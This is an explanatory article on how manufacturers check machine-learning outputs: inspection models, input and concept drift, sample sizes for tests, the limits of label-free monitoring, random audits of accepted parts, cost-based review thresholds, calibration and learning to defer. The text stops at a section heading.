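# Human verification of machine-learning outputs in manufacturing and the limits of automated validation

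## How machine-learning predictions are used and checked in factories

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Manufacturers use it to inspect parts, estimate a product's quality before a laboratory can measure it, find faults in machines and draft documents. The software can be wrong in any of these uses, so manufacturers need a way to catch its mistakes. Engineers can automate part of this checking by comparing the software's answers with known correct ones and counting the errors. People on the line, in the laboratory or in the maintenance shop do the rest by examining the part, machine or document itself.

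AI use among EU manufacturers is growing quickly from a low base. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in EU Industry* (Polozova and Salikhov, 2026) tabulates figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, on manufacturers with ten or more employees. In 2025, 17.27% of them used at least one AI technology, up from 10.57% in 2024 and 6.93% in 2021. The share was 41.32% among drug makers and 12.47% among makers of food, drink and tobacco. By country, it ranged from 3.2% in Romania to 39.8% in Belgium. Manufacturing still trails EU business as a whole, where the share was 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

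These surveys count any use of AI, including a chatbot in the sales office. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* reports that, in the 2024 round of the Eurostat survey, 2.8% of EU manufacturers used AI to optimise production processes, a category that includes quality control and predictive maintenance, and 2.7% used image recognition. The share of factories that use a model to judge parts is therefore probably far below the headline figure.

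US figures look similar. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts AI use at 18% of all US firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Modern Distribution Management's *Census*, a trade-press summary of the Census data, places manufacturing below that average. These figures quickly go out of date. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of enterprises using AI rose 17 percentage points in one year across the surveyed sectors.

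### What a model is

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in data, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the photograph is to show a defect. To train the model, engineers collect examples, each with a label that gives the correct answer. A training program compares the model's output with the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection.

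The engineers then test the model on examples they kept out of training, because a model can fit its training examples closely and still fail on others. If the plant needs a yes-or-no decision, they choose a threshold, and the line rejects every part that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more defects but also rejects more good parts.

Accurate labels are hard to obtain because a label usually records an inspector's opinion, and inspectors disagree with one another. The ground truth is the actual state of the part. Establishing it requires a measurement or examination more reliable than the model, such as cutting open a solder joint and examining it under a microscope. Few plants can afford to do this for thousands of training images.

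Defects are also scarce. Erkinov (2026), in *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing*, proposes a camera system for a woven-carpet plant, assuming that some kinds of fault may appear only a handful of times a month. The system therefore starts with no defect examples. Its first model stores descriptions of patches of good carpet and scores each new patch by its distance from them. Inspectors look at the high-scoring patches, confirm or reject each fault, and name the ones they confirm. Their verdicts become the labels for a second generation of models that can recognise particular faults. The paper describes a plan and reports no measured results. As the design illustrates, checking outputs and making training data are often the same job, so an inspector who wrongly rejects a real fault also mislabels it for the next model.

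### Four kinds of output

The most familiar kind of prediction is a decision on an image. A model takes a photograph, X-ray or infrared scan of a part and either accepts the part or flags it as suspect. A sorting mechanism or a worker then acts on the result. EU-OSHA's *Artificial Intelligence-Based System for Product Inspection in Manufacturing (ID3)*, a case study by the EU's workplace-safety agency, describes a German plant that makes over 1,200 different products for switching and circuit protection. An automated X-ray test there examines solder points that a worker cannot easily see. Each false alarm required a worker to do a long test that demanded close concentration, so the plant added a model that estimates, from the X-ray images and earlier data, whether an alarm is real. A worker now tests the piece by hand, at a separate workstation, only if the alarm looks real.

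When the model flags a workpiece as suspect, a worker tests it at the workstation and soon finds out whether the model was right. The plant may never find out whether a workpiece the model passed was sound, or may find out only when it fails in a later test or in a customer's switch cabinet. Most inspection systems that send only suspect parts to a person have this imbalance. The plant learns about false alarms every day but discovers missed defects only by chance, unless it also checks parts the model passed. The system may also affect workers' skills over time. EU-OSHA expects experienced workers at the plant to keep their skill, since they still test the suspect pieces, but notes that newcomers could find it hard to acquire.

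A second kind of output is a prediction of a quality value that takes a long time to measure. A model uses temperatures, pressures and flow rates to estimate, for example, the strength of a moulded part or the moisture of a powder. The laboratory measures the same quantity hours or days later, and only for a few samples, because the test often destroys them. Meanwhile, a process engineer or an automatic controller uses the prediction to adjust the process. By the time the laboratory results arrive, the plant has made much more product. The OECD lists slow feedback loops and the high cost of failed experiments among the obstacles to tuning processes with AI, for example in setting injection pressure to reduce rejects.

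Fault diagnosis models monitor the machine instead of the product. They use vibration, motor current, temperature and alarm history to predict a probable fault or estimate the time to failure, often with advice to the operator. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that draws on work with automotive, aerospace and coating companies, proposes giving such advice as a checklist or a suggested machine adjustment. An operator or technician decides whether to follow it. Whether the prediction was right becomes clear only when someone opens the machine, and sometimes not even then. If a technician replaces a bearing on the model's advice and throws the old one away, nobody will know how much longer it would have lasted. Serious failures are also rare, so there is little data to train on, and a model built for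 one type of equipment may not work on another.

The newest kind of machine-learning output in factories is generated text. A large language model, trained on a vast body of writing to predict what text comes next, drafts a work instruction, procedure or report from a request and material such as machine manuals, old procedures or batch data. An employee then edits and approves the draft. No instrument measures whether a procedure is right, so the reviewer has to compare it with the source documents and the current state of the machine. A wrong torque value can be hard to notice because the text around it still reads smoothly. Some errors will become apparent only when a person carries out the step.

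### Approving and supervising

People can oversee any of these outputs in two ways. They can be "in the loop", where a person must review the output before it takes effect, or "on the loop", where the output takes effect by itself while a person watches and can step in. Fagan (2022), in *On the Loop*, an opinion piece in the gear industry's trade press, argues that faster automation pushes people towards the supervising role, and that they are bad at it because they get bored and the machine may act before they have had time to question it. Psychologists call two of the resulting failures automation complacency (checking a system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant) and automation bias (giving its advice too much weight).

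Real systems tend to mix these positions. At the German solder station, a worker tests every piece that the model marks as a probable error before the final decision, but the dismissed alarms take effect without human review. In the workflow that Oppermann and colleagues sketch, monitoring runs continuously and automatically, and people step in when they receive an alert or when they choose to look up results, for a spot check or to meet a regulation. Calling a whole system "human-in-the-loop" can therefore mislead. It is safer to ask, for each output separately, whether a person reviews it before it takes effect.

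### An example line

Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day and 1% of them are defective. A classifier, a model that sorts items into classes, examines an image of every part and flags 95% of the defective parts and 2% of the good ones. One day's production then divides as follows:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good parts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
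| All parts | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The 5 defective parts that the line accepts are escapes, and the 198 good parts that the classifier flags are false rejects. Of the 293 flagged parts, 95 (32%) are defective, so a worker who examines them will find nothing wrong with about two in three. Good parts outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on good parts produces many false rejects, which can make a working model seem broken.

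The share of flagged parts that are actually defective also depends on the defect rate, even if the model stays the same. If the plant improved its process until only 0.1% of parts were defective, the same classifier would catch nine or ten defects a day and wrongly reject roughly 200 good parts. Only about one flag in 22 would be real, which would make the reviewer's job duller.

Plants send only the flagged parts to people because reviewing every verdict would leave too little time for each. One worker approving all 10,000 verdicts in an eight-hour shift would have under three seconds per verdict, compared with about 98 seconds per part if the worker examined only the 293 flags. But the worker would never see the 5 escapes, the defective parts that the model passed. Even a perfect review of the flags, which would rescue all 198 good parts, would leave those 5 undetected, and a careless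 review would add to them by clearing some of the 95 real defects.

### Why a tested model can go wrong

All the numbers above are reliable only if future parts resemble the ones in the test, and in a factory they often don't. A plant introduces new products and changes suppliers. Cutting tools wear, and the burrs they leave on an edge grow a little every day. Cleaning can leave a film on a part or remove one from a camera lens. Lamps dim, sensors age and read slightly high or low, and the next shift may load the parts at a different angle or run the machine slightly hotter. Some of this variety is the reason for automating. The German plant wanted smaller batches with more variation between them, which also means that its models are used on unfamiliar work more often.

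These changes can disrupt a model in two ways. Input drift is a change in the data the model receives. If a carpet mill switches to a new dye, its cameras record a shade that was absent from the training images, although a broken thread still counts as a defect. Erkinov would handle this by regularly updating the stored description of good carpet. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. For example, a thin line on a plastic housing may always have been a harmless mark from the mould, but after a change of resin, some housings have hairline cracks that look just like it, so the model can no longer treat every such line as harmless.

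If *x* is the input and *y* is the correct answer, input drift changes *p*(*x*), how often each kind of input occurs, and concept drift changes *p*(*y* | *x*), how likely each answer is given the input. One cause can produce both. For example, an ageing thermometer that reads three degrees low shifts the recorded temperatures and changes what a reading of 180 °C implies about the product.

On the example line, the two kinds of drift could look very different to reviewers. If a new surface finish made good parts look strange to the classifier and tripled its error rate on them to 6%, false rejects would jump from 198 to 594 a day, and reviewers would notice within hours. (Input drift can also be hard to notice, as when a dimming lamp hides scratches.) If instead the hairline cracks cut the share of defects that the classifier catches from 95% to 80%, with the defect rate still at 1%, escapes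 would rise from 5 to 20 a day. Daily flags would fall only from 293 to 278, and reviewers would have no reason to notice because chance alone moves that count by about 17 on a typical day.

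## What automated validation can and cannot show

Plants have several automatic checks that might catch a fall in detection like that one. Engineers test the model on labelled examples before release. Once it is running, software can apply rules to the incoming data, compare new data with old, and chart how often the model flags a part. Only the test before release uses known correct answers. The other checks run on live production, before anyone has established which parts are defective, so they are practical to apply to every part but cannot directly measure how many defects the model misses.

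### Held-out tests

A held-out test directly counts a model's errors on examples kept out of training, but the choice of examples can greatly change the result.

Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, photographed gear wheels and similar parts from two used car gearboxes. They cut the photographs into 15,588 patches, labelled each patch as acceptable or not, and trained several neural networks on them. When they split the patches at random into training and test sets, every fully trained network reached an F1 score above 96%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of defects that the model finds. When they kept a whole category of component, such as the synchronizer collars, out of training and tested on it, average scores fell to between 63% and 71%. Changing the training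 method to try to make a network rely less on the type of component raised one network's score from about 71% to 76%.

The random split made the task easier because all the patches came from only 46 parts, so almost every test patch came from a part that was also in the training set. Most parts were either mostly good or mostly damaged, so a network could score well by recognising the part instead of the damage, as the researchers suspect some did. A random split may be enough for a plant that will make the same few parts for years. If a plant plans to launch a new housing next month, its engineers should keep a whole product, supplier or month of production out of training and test on that. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of change the engineers thought to include.

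A held-out test is also limited by its labels, because it counts any disagreement with them as an error. If an inspector mislabels a good part, a correct verdict from the model counts as an error, and if both the inspector and the model overlook a crack, the miss counts as a success. When Bauer and colleagues re-examined 635 patches on which their model was unsure, they changed 106 of the labels.

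### How many parts a test needs

Suppose a plant tests *n* parts and the model makes no mistake. If its true failure rate were *p*, and the parts were independent of one another, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the plant needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

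For a rate of 0.1%, *n* is 2,995 parts, and for 10 per million it is about 300,000. A useful approximation is 3 divided by *p*. These numbers assume no failures in the test. With one failure, the plant would need about 4,700 parts to support the 0.1% claim.

If a failure means a missed defect, *n* includes only defective parts. The example line makes 100 of those a day, so showing that the model misses fewer than 0.1% of them would require using a more reliable method to find every defective part from 30 days of production, and the model would have to catch them all. A test set of 10,000 parts from ordinary production contains only about 100 defective ones. If the model catches 95 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%.

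The formula also fails if the test examples resemble one another too closely. Three thousand patches cut from 46 gearbox parts amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Even a large test only measures performance on parts from the process that supplied them, so a clean result on 300,000 housings is weak evidence of how the model will perform on housings made from next month's resin.

### Rules for incoming data

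The simplest live checks are rules about individual signals. Software can reject a missing value, a temperature outside the physically possible range, an image of the wrong size or a reading with an old timestamp. Rules can also link signals. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), engineers often check consistency by requiring that one column of a table determine another. For example, a rule might require each part number to always appear with the same mould.

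Such rules are good at finding broken cables, frozen sensors, swapped units and software updates that rename a field. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of model monitoring, calls the results of such faults unnatural drift, because the data change although the world they describe does not. The rules miss values that are plausible but wrong. If a rule allows anything from 150 to 200 °C, a thermometer that reads three degrees low will pass as long as its readings stay within that range.

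### Tests for input drift

A comparison of many readings at once might expose that thermometer. Engineers keep a reference set from a period when the model worked well and use a statistical test to compare recent data with it. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value *z*, let *F*₁(*z*) be the share of reference readings at or below *z*, and *F*₂(*z*) the same share for the new readings. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

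*D* = max |*F*₁(*z*) − *F*₂(*z*)|

Suppose a camera measures the average brightness of five reference parts as 50, 52, 53, 56 and 58, and of five new parts as 54, 55, 57, 59 and 61. Three of the five reference readings are at or below 53, and none of the new ones are, so the gap between the two proportions is 0.6. The gap is smaller at every other reading, so *D* = 0.6. Even if nothing had changed, two samples of five would differ by this much or more about 36% of the time, so an engineer would have no reason to act on this result.

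Large samples bring the opposite problem. The gap needed for significance at the usual 5% level falls from about 0.19 with 100 readings in each set to about 0.019 with 10,000. If the readings follow a bell curve, an average shift of a twentieth of a standard deviation produces a gap of about 0.019, and on most lines the afternoon readings probably differ from the morning readings by more than that.

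*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) reports that every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on its sales-prediction models was highly significant, but none of the results mattered for operations. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the research and practitioner literature, notes that methods based on data distributions need no labels but may find shifts that do not affect overall performance. Plants therefore need a threshold for how large a shift matters, as well as one for statistical significance, and choosing the size threshold takes knowledge of the process.

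Input-drift tests have a solid theoretical basis. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, explain that drift is statistical dependence between data and time. If knowing when the line made a part helps an engineer predict how its image will look, the inputs have drifted. Good tests of dependence exist, so with enough data a suitable detector can find any input drift.

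But "enough" can mean a great deal of data, and testing one signal at a time misses some kinds of drift no matter how much data is available. Hinder and colleagues point out that drift can consist solely of a change in the correlation between signals. For example, mould temperature and injection pressure might stop rising together while each keeps the same distribution, and separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests would not detect the change.

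Drift that affects few parts is also easy to miss, because these tests give every part equal weight, including the rare ones that matter most to an inspection system. Suppose detection on the example line falls from 95% to 70% because 25 of the day's 100 defects now look different. Changing the readings of 25 parts out of 10,000 can shift *D* by at most 0.0025, far below the 0.019 needed for significance.

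### A data-quality system in a steel plant

Engineers can combine data rules, drift tests and automatic retraining in one system. Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin built one for Uddeholm, a Swedish steelmaker, and describe it in *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025). The system monitors a pump that lowers the pressure in a furnace's vacuum chamber. Each pumping cycle lasts up to 20 minutes, and a sensor records the pressure ten times a second. A model uses the first two minutes of readings to predict the lowest pressure the cycle will reach, so that staff can stop a bad cycle early.

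The system gives each batch of readings a quality score based on five measures:

- the share of anomalous values
- the share of missing values
- the share of values within permitted limits
- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from a reference set
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ

Data with a low score stay out of the training set. A separate drift detector compares each new batch with the reference and starts retraining when the difference is unusually large. Calculating the quality scores directly was slow, so a second model learned to estimate them.

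The system updated itself 20 times with the drift detector at the setting that triggered the most updates, and its predictions accounted for about 94% of the variation in the final pressure. Bayram and colleagues report a 12% improvement over a model that never retrained and ignored data quality. Total processing time was 193.33 seconds, compared with 801.83 seconds when quality scores were calculated directly. Filtering out data that scored below 25 on a quality scale from 0 to 100 gave the best predictions, while a cut-off of 90 made them much worse because it discarded too much useful data.

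This is good evidence that automatic maintenance can work on a real industrial process. The 12% gain is harder to interpret, because the comparison model had neither the filtering nor the retraining, and either could account for most of it. A low quality score is also ambiguous, because two of the five measures give lower scores to data that differs from the reference. Until the system updates its reference, accurate data from a new kind of cycle could score as badly as data from a faulty sensor.

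The plant also learns the true lowest pressure within 20 minutes of the start of each pump cycle, at no extra cost, which is an advantage that most inspection lines lack. The researchers could therefore measure the model's errors continuously and use fresh correct answers each time they retrained it. The German solder plant gets no such answers for the X-ray alarms that its model dismisses.

### What the flag count hides

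Where correct answers are missing, many plants chart the share of parts that the model flags. If the line makes *N* parts, a share *π* of them defective, and the model flags a share *d* of the defective parts and *f* of the good ones, then

flags = *N* [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

The chart quickly shows when an out-of-focus camera makes the model reject everything, or when a new surface finish triples *f*. It does not show changes in *d* as well, because defects are rare and contribute few of the flags. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, a study of credit-scoring models, Solozobov (2026) lists rejection rates and manual review volumes among the indirect signs of trouble and notes that they miss gradual drift within the tolerance band.

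On the example line, the fall in detection from 95% to 70% would lower daily flags only from 293 to 268, while escapes would rise from 5 to 30. A drop of 25 flags is about one and a half times the typical day-to-day variation, so nobody would notice it on the first day. It would stand out in a five-day average, but the plant could not tell from the flag count alone whether detection had worsened or the line was making fewer defective parts.

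| Daily count | Before | Detection falls to 70% | Defect rate falls to 0.74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts made | 100 | 100 | 74 |
| Flagged, defective | 95 | 70 | 70 |
| Flagged, good | 198 | 198 | 199 |
| All flags | 293 | 268 | 269 |
| Escapes | 5 | 30 | 4 |

In the last column, the model performs as well as before and the process has improved. Even a reviewer who examined every flagged part without error would find about 70 defects and just under 200 good parts in both cases. The cases differ only in the accepted parts, which nobody examines, so managers could conclude that the moulding shop had cut defects by 26% when six times as many defective parts were reaching customers.

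The flag equation has three unknowns, so one count cannot determine them. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) extends the equation to any number of classes and solves it for how common each class is. The method needs a labelled sample to estimate the model's error rates, and it assumes that each class still looks the way it did in that sample. That assumption fails when new cracks start to look like harmless mould marks.

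### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal accuracy

In general, even a more sophisticated monitor can't separate the two cases. For example, two factories could use the same model and have cameras that record exactly the same images. In each factory, the model accepts 200 housings a day that have a thin line on the surface. Every line in the first factory is a harmless mark from the mould, but 25 of those housings in the second are cracked. Any program that works only from the images and the model's outputs receives identical data in both factories, so it must report the same accuracy for both and be wrong about at least one. Collecting more images would not help, because those would be identical too.

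Researchers have proved several versions of this result under different assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied when a program can learn a good classifier for new conditions from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. They considered three assumptions: that the old and new inputs are similar, that some available classifier does well on both, and that the chance of each label for a given input has not changed. They proved that the third assumption does not guarantee success, even when combined with one of the other two. They also showed that a common remedy, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs, can greatly help in one task and do serious damage in another that looks identical from the available inputs.

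*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines how to estimate an existing model's current accuracy, which is what a plant usually needs to know. It shows that even with perfect knowledge of the old data, including its labels, and of the new inputs, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be calculated only if further assumptions determine *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best possible classifier.

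They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, but surface marks on parts can also serve as an example. Suppose 10% of parts used to be defective, 90% of defective parts and 10% of good parts had a mark, and the model rejects every marked part. Then 18% of parts had a mark, and the model was wrong on 10% of parts. Now 34% have a mark. If defective and good parts are each as likely to be marked as before, the defect rate must have risen to 30%, and the model is still wrong on 10% of parts. If instead marked and unmarked parts are each as likely to be defective as before (one in two for marked parts), the model is now wrong on about 18%. A method that estimates the error rate correctly in one of these situations will get it wrong in the other, and the unlabelled images do not show which situation the plant is in.

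These theorems do not rule out methods that work under some kinds of change. Garg and colleagues themselves propose one that estimates accuracy from the share of new examples on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. On standard image and text collections, its estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods. They add that it must fail under some kinds of change.

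Newer methods still make sizeable errors. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests many ways of estimating sensitivity (the detection rate) and precision (the share of flags that are right) without labels. On one image collection with artificial shifts, the methods' average errors ranged from 8.5 to 42.4 percentage points. Even an 8.5-point error would be about a third the size of the fall from 95% to 70%.

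Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, proved that no detector can reliably find every change in *p*(*y* | *x*), even with labels and unlimited data. Universal detectors do exist for input drift. They also found that a change in a model's error rate is an unreliable sign of concept drift. The error rate can rise because the line is making more parts that are hard to classify, even though the correct verdict on each kind of part is the same. A rising error rate is still a useful warning, since manufacturers want to know about escapes whatever their cause, but an engineer has to work out whether the correct verdicts have changed or only the mix of parts.

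Work from 2026 mostly makes these limits more precise. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for models that return several plausible labels when they are uncertain. Two situations can have the same old labels and the same new inputs but need different cut-offs, and more unlabelled data cannot show which situation applies. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank company shares, proves that if only the relation between inputs and answers changes, no summary of a model's predicted errors on the inputs can detect the change better than chance.

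Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million loans with four label-free monitors. Changing the loans' outcomes but not the applicants' data left every monitor's reading unchanged in every period. This was inevitable because none of the monitors uses outcomes, but it confirms that a plant cannot solve the problem by adding more monitors of the same kind.

### Using knowledge of the process

To learn about accuracy, then, a plant needs either new labels or good reasons to believe that certain things have stayed the same. Such reasons usually come from outside the model's data. Leest and colleagues describe an online shop whose monitor raises an alarm because younger users are visiting fewer pages. Three different causes could produce the same alarm. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers might have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale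 might have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a database change might have corrupted the records, in which case someone has to repair them.

A brightness alarm on a line that makes plastic housings is just as ambiguous. The plant may have switched to a lighter colour or to a resin that cracks in a new way, or a software update may have changed the camera's exposure. An engineer with the production schedule, resin lot numbers and maintenance log could probably identify the cause within minutes.

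Leest and colleagues found 20 recurring patterns in how monitoring research uses such context. Of the 94 studies, 39 used conditions while the system was running, such as the weather or the status of a data-processing job. Thirty-four used structural knowledge, such as which groups of cases behave differently or what causes what, and 45 used expectations about the data, including permitted limits and the likely effects of planned events. In practice, engineers often leave this knowledge in chat messages and personal notes, where the next engineer may not find it.

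The review catalogues methods and does not measure how many more failures a factory would catch by using context. Context is probably most useful for handling alarms, because it helps engineers rule out harmless causes and find faults faster. It can also prompt a check when no alarm has sounded. If the log shows a new resin on Tuesday, engineers have reason to doubt Monday's assumptions even if every chart is flat, although they cannot learn from the log how many of Tuesday's housings are cracked.

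### Auditing accepted parts

To find that out, someone has to examine housings that the model accepted. An audit sample is a random selection of accepted parts that a person or a more reliable instrument examines. On the example line, 5 of the 9,707 accepted parts were defective before detection fell, and afterwards 30 of 9,732 were. If *e* is the share of accepted parts that are defective, a perfect examination of 300 of them finds at least one defect with probability

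1 − (1 − *e*)^300

This is about 14% before the drop in flags and about 60% after it. The audit also helps distinguish between the two explanations for the drop. If the process had improved, it would let through only 4 defective parts a day, and the audit would find a defect slightly less often than before.

One day's result is weak evidence. If all 300 parts are good, the formula for clean tests supports only the claim that fewer than 1% of accepted parts are defective, so up to 96 defective parts could have escaped that day. Combining several days gives much stronger evidence. Suppose the plant investigates whenever a five-day week of audits finds three or more defects. That would happen by chance in about 4% of weeks with detection at 95%, and in about 84% of weeks with detection at 70%.

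An audit of 300 parts is slightly larger than the day's set of flagged parts, so at the same 98 seconds per part it would occupy a second worker for a full shift. The audited parts also have to be a random sample. Having a person check the parts on which the model is least confident is a different, useful check, but it can miss defects that the model accepts with high confidence.

Measuring the detection rate takes still more work, because the audit has to collect enough defective parts. Han and colleagues derive a minimum audit size that has the same form as the clean-test formula. With two classes, good and defective, their method needs at least 86 examples of each to set a useful cut-off with 95% confidence, if the model must include the right answer 95% of the time in each class. At a defect rate of 1%, finding 86 defective parts by random sampling would require examining about 8,600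 parts.

Estimating the overall share of correct verdicts is easier. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs stay the same and the correct answers change at random. The audit then only has to estimate one number, the share of the old model's answers that are still right.

Audits also can't reveal a problem until the examination results arrive. *What Changed?* (2026), a study of drift detection, delayed the labels in its experiments by 1,000 and then 2,000 samples. The detector then took 2,300 and 3,300 samples, instead of 1,300, to find a change in the relation between inputs and answers. The delays did not affect its detection of input drift. If the plant sends its audit parts to a laboratory that takes five working days, the fall in detection would let through another 125 defective parts before the first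 result came back.

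## Sending uncertain predictions to a person

Random audits are an inefficient way to correct individual decisions because the model got most of the sampled parts right. Many systems instead use the model's output to sort cases, handling clear ones automatically and sending doubtful ones to a person.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that let a model decline to answer when its prediction is likely to be wrong. An ordinary model returns an answer even then. A draft EU rule for drug makers calls a declined prediction "undecided". The term "reject" is confusing in a factory, where rejecting a part means scrapping it, so "send to review" is clearer.

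### When review is worth its cost

A part should go to a person if review costs less than the expected cost of either automatic decision. This rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, published in 1970. Suppose an escape costs a plant 500 euros, a false reject 5 euros and a review 0.50 euros. If a part has probability *p* of being defective, the expected costs are:

- 500*p* for accepting it
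- 5(1 − *p*) for rejecting it
- 0.50 for sending it to a reviewer who never makes a mistake

Review is cheaper than accepting a part if *p* is above 0.1%, and cheaper than scrapping it if *p* is below 90%, so the line should send parts in that range to a person, accept those below it and scrap those above it. The range is lopsided because an escape costs 100 times as much as a false reject. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that if both errors cost the same and a review costs a fraction *c* of that amount, the range runs from *c* to 1 − *c*. Review costs can also vary from part to part, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for. Looking at a scratch is cheaper than cutting open a solder joint, so a plant should tolerate more doubt about the joint before sending it to review.

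On the example line, 1% of parts are defective, so accepting a part without looking at it would cost 5 euros on average. Without a model, the plant would save money by reviewing every part. The model saves money by finding parts that are safe enough to skip. When it catches 95% of defects, about 0.05% of the accepted parts are defective, and the expected loss per accepted part is 0.26 euros, about half the cost of a review. If detection falls to 70%, the loss rises to 1.54 euros, three times the cost of a review. The plant should then review many of the parts it is accepting, but it will do so only if their scores rise too.

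Reviewers make mistakes as well. Let *m* be the share of defective parts that a reviewer passes and *g* the share of good parts that the reviewer rejects. A review then costs

0.50 + 500*pm* + 5(1 − *p*)*g*

and the range of parts worth reviewing shrinks quickly, mostly from the top:

| Defects the reviewer misses | Good parts the reviewer rejects | Review if *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.10% and 90% |
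| 1% | 2% | 0.12% and 44% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.13% and 15% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.15% and 4% |

On the example line, scrapping all 293 flagged parts would waste 198 good ones a day, at a cost of 990 euros. A reviewer who made no mistakes would prevent that waste for 146.50 euros. But a reviewer who misses 5% of defects would clear almost five defective parts a day, bringing the total cost to about 2,500 euros. At these prices, the plant would do better to scrap every flagged part without review, or to have the reviewer examine only the flagged parts with low scores.

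The rule also leaves out how many parts a reviewer has time to check. Engineers can plot the error rate of the automatic decisions against the share of cases sent to review, then choose a share that the plant has enough reviewers to handle. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this common graph. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises cost while keeping the share sent to review below a fixed limit.

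### Calibration

This arithmetic depends on *p* being right. A model is calibrated if about 20% of the parts it scores at 20% are defective, and likewise for every other score. Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls impossible to know in practice. According to work by Fumera and colleagues, summarised in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. Fumera's group proposed a separate threshold for each class.

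The training set is a common cause of poor calibration. Because defects are scarce, engineers often train a model on equal numbers of good and defective parts. A score of 50% from such a model means the image is equally typical of good and defective parts. On a line where 1% of parts are defective, the true probability that this part is defective is also 1%. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the line's defect rate, or fit a curve that converts raw scores into the defect rates they observe in a fresh labelled sample.

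The scores need to be accurate only near the two thresholds, since a part with a 95% defect probability is handled the same way as one with 99%. But the lower threshold is 0.1%, and by the clean-test formula, confirming a rate that low takes about 3,000 low-scoring parts with no defects.

A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. A model that gave every part on the example line a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would send all 10,000 parts to review.

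### Learning where the person does better

Even when the model's probabilities are accurate, Chow's rule treats the reviewer as equally reliable on every part. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of both dust marks and hairline cracks. A person who can wipe the part might correctly classify 98% of the dust marks but only 85% of the cracks. Sending both to the person would then reduce errors on dust marks but increase them on cracks.

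In "learning to defer", the model learns from examples which cases to hand over. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) does this with a network that has one output for each class and an extra output for "defer". Each training example needs an input *x*, the correct answer *y* and the answer an expert gave. Training minimises

loss = −log *p*_*y*(*x*) − *r* log *p*_defer(*x*)

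where each *p* is one of the network's outputs and *r* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term raises the output for the correct class. The second raises the defer output on the kinds of part that the expert tends to get right. In use, the system hands a part over if the defer output is larger than every class output.

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) explains that, with enough data, minimising this loss leads to the best possible division of work. The expert may outperform the best possible classifier, because the expert can know things that are missing from the model's input. For example, an inspector can tilt a housing under the lamp or remember that the mould was repaired that morning.

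The method needs many parts with both a reviewer's verdict and the ground truth. Mozannar and Sontag left limited and biased expert data as open problems. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) addresses the shortage by choosing which examples to show the expert, so that as few as possible are needed to learn where the expert errs. A more basic problem is that many factories have no label except the inspector's verdict. The expert then appears to be right every time, and the model learns to hand over almost everything. A plant with three shifts also has several experts, whose strengths may differ.

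### Finding the images a model got wrong

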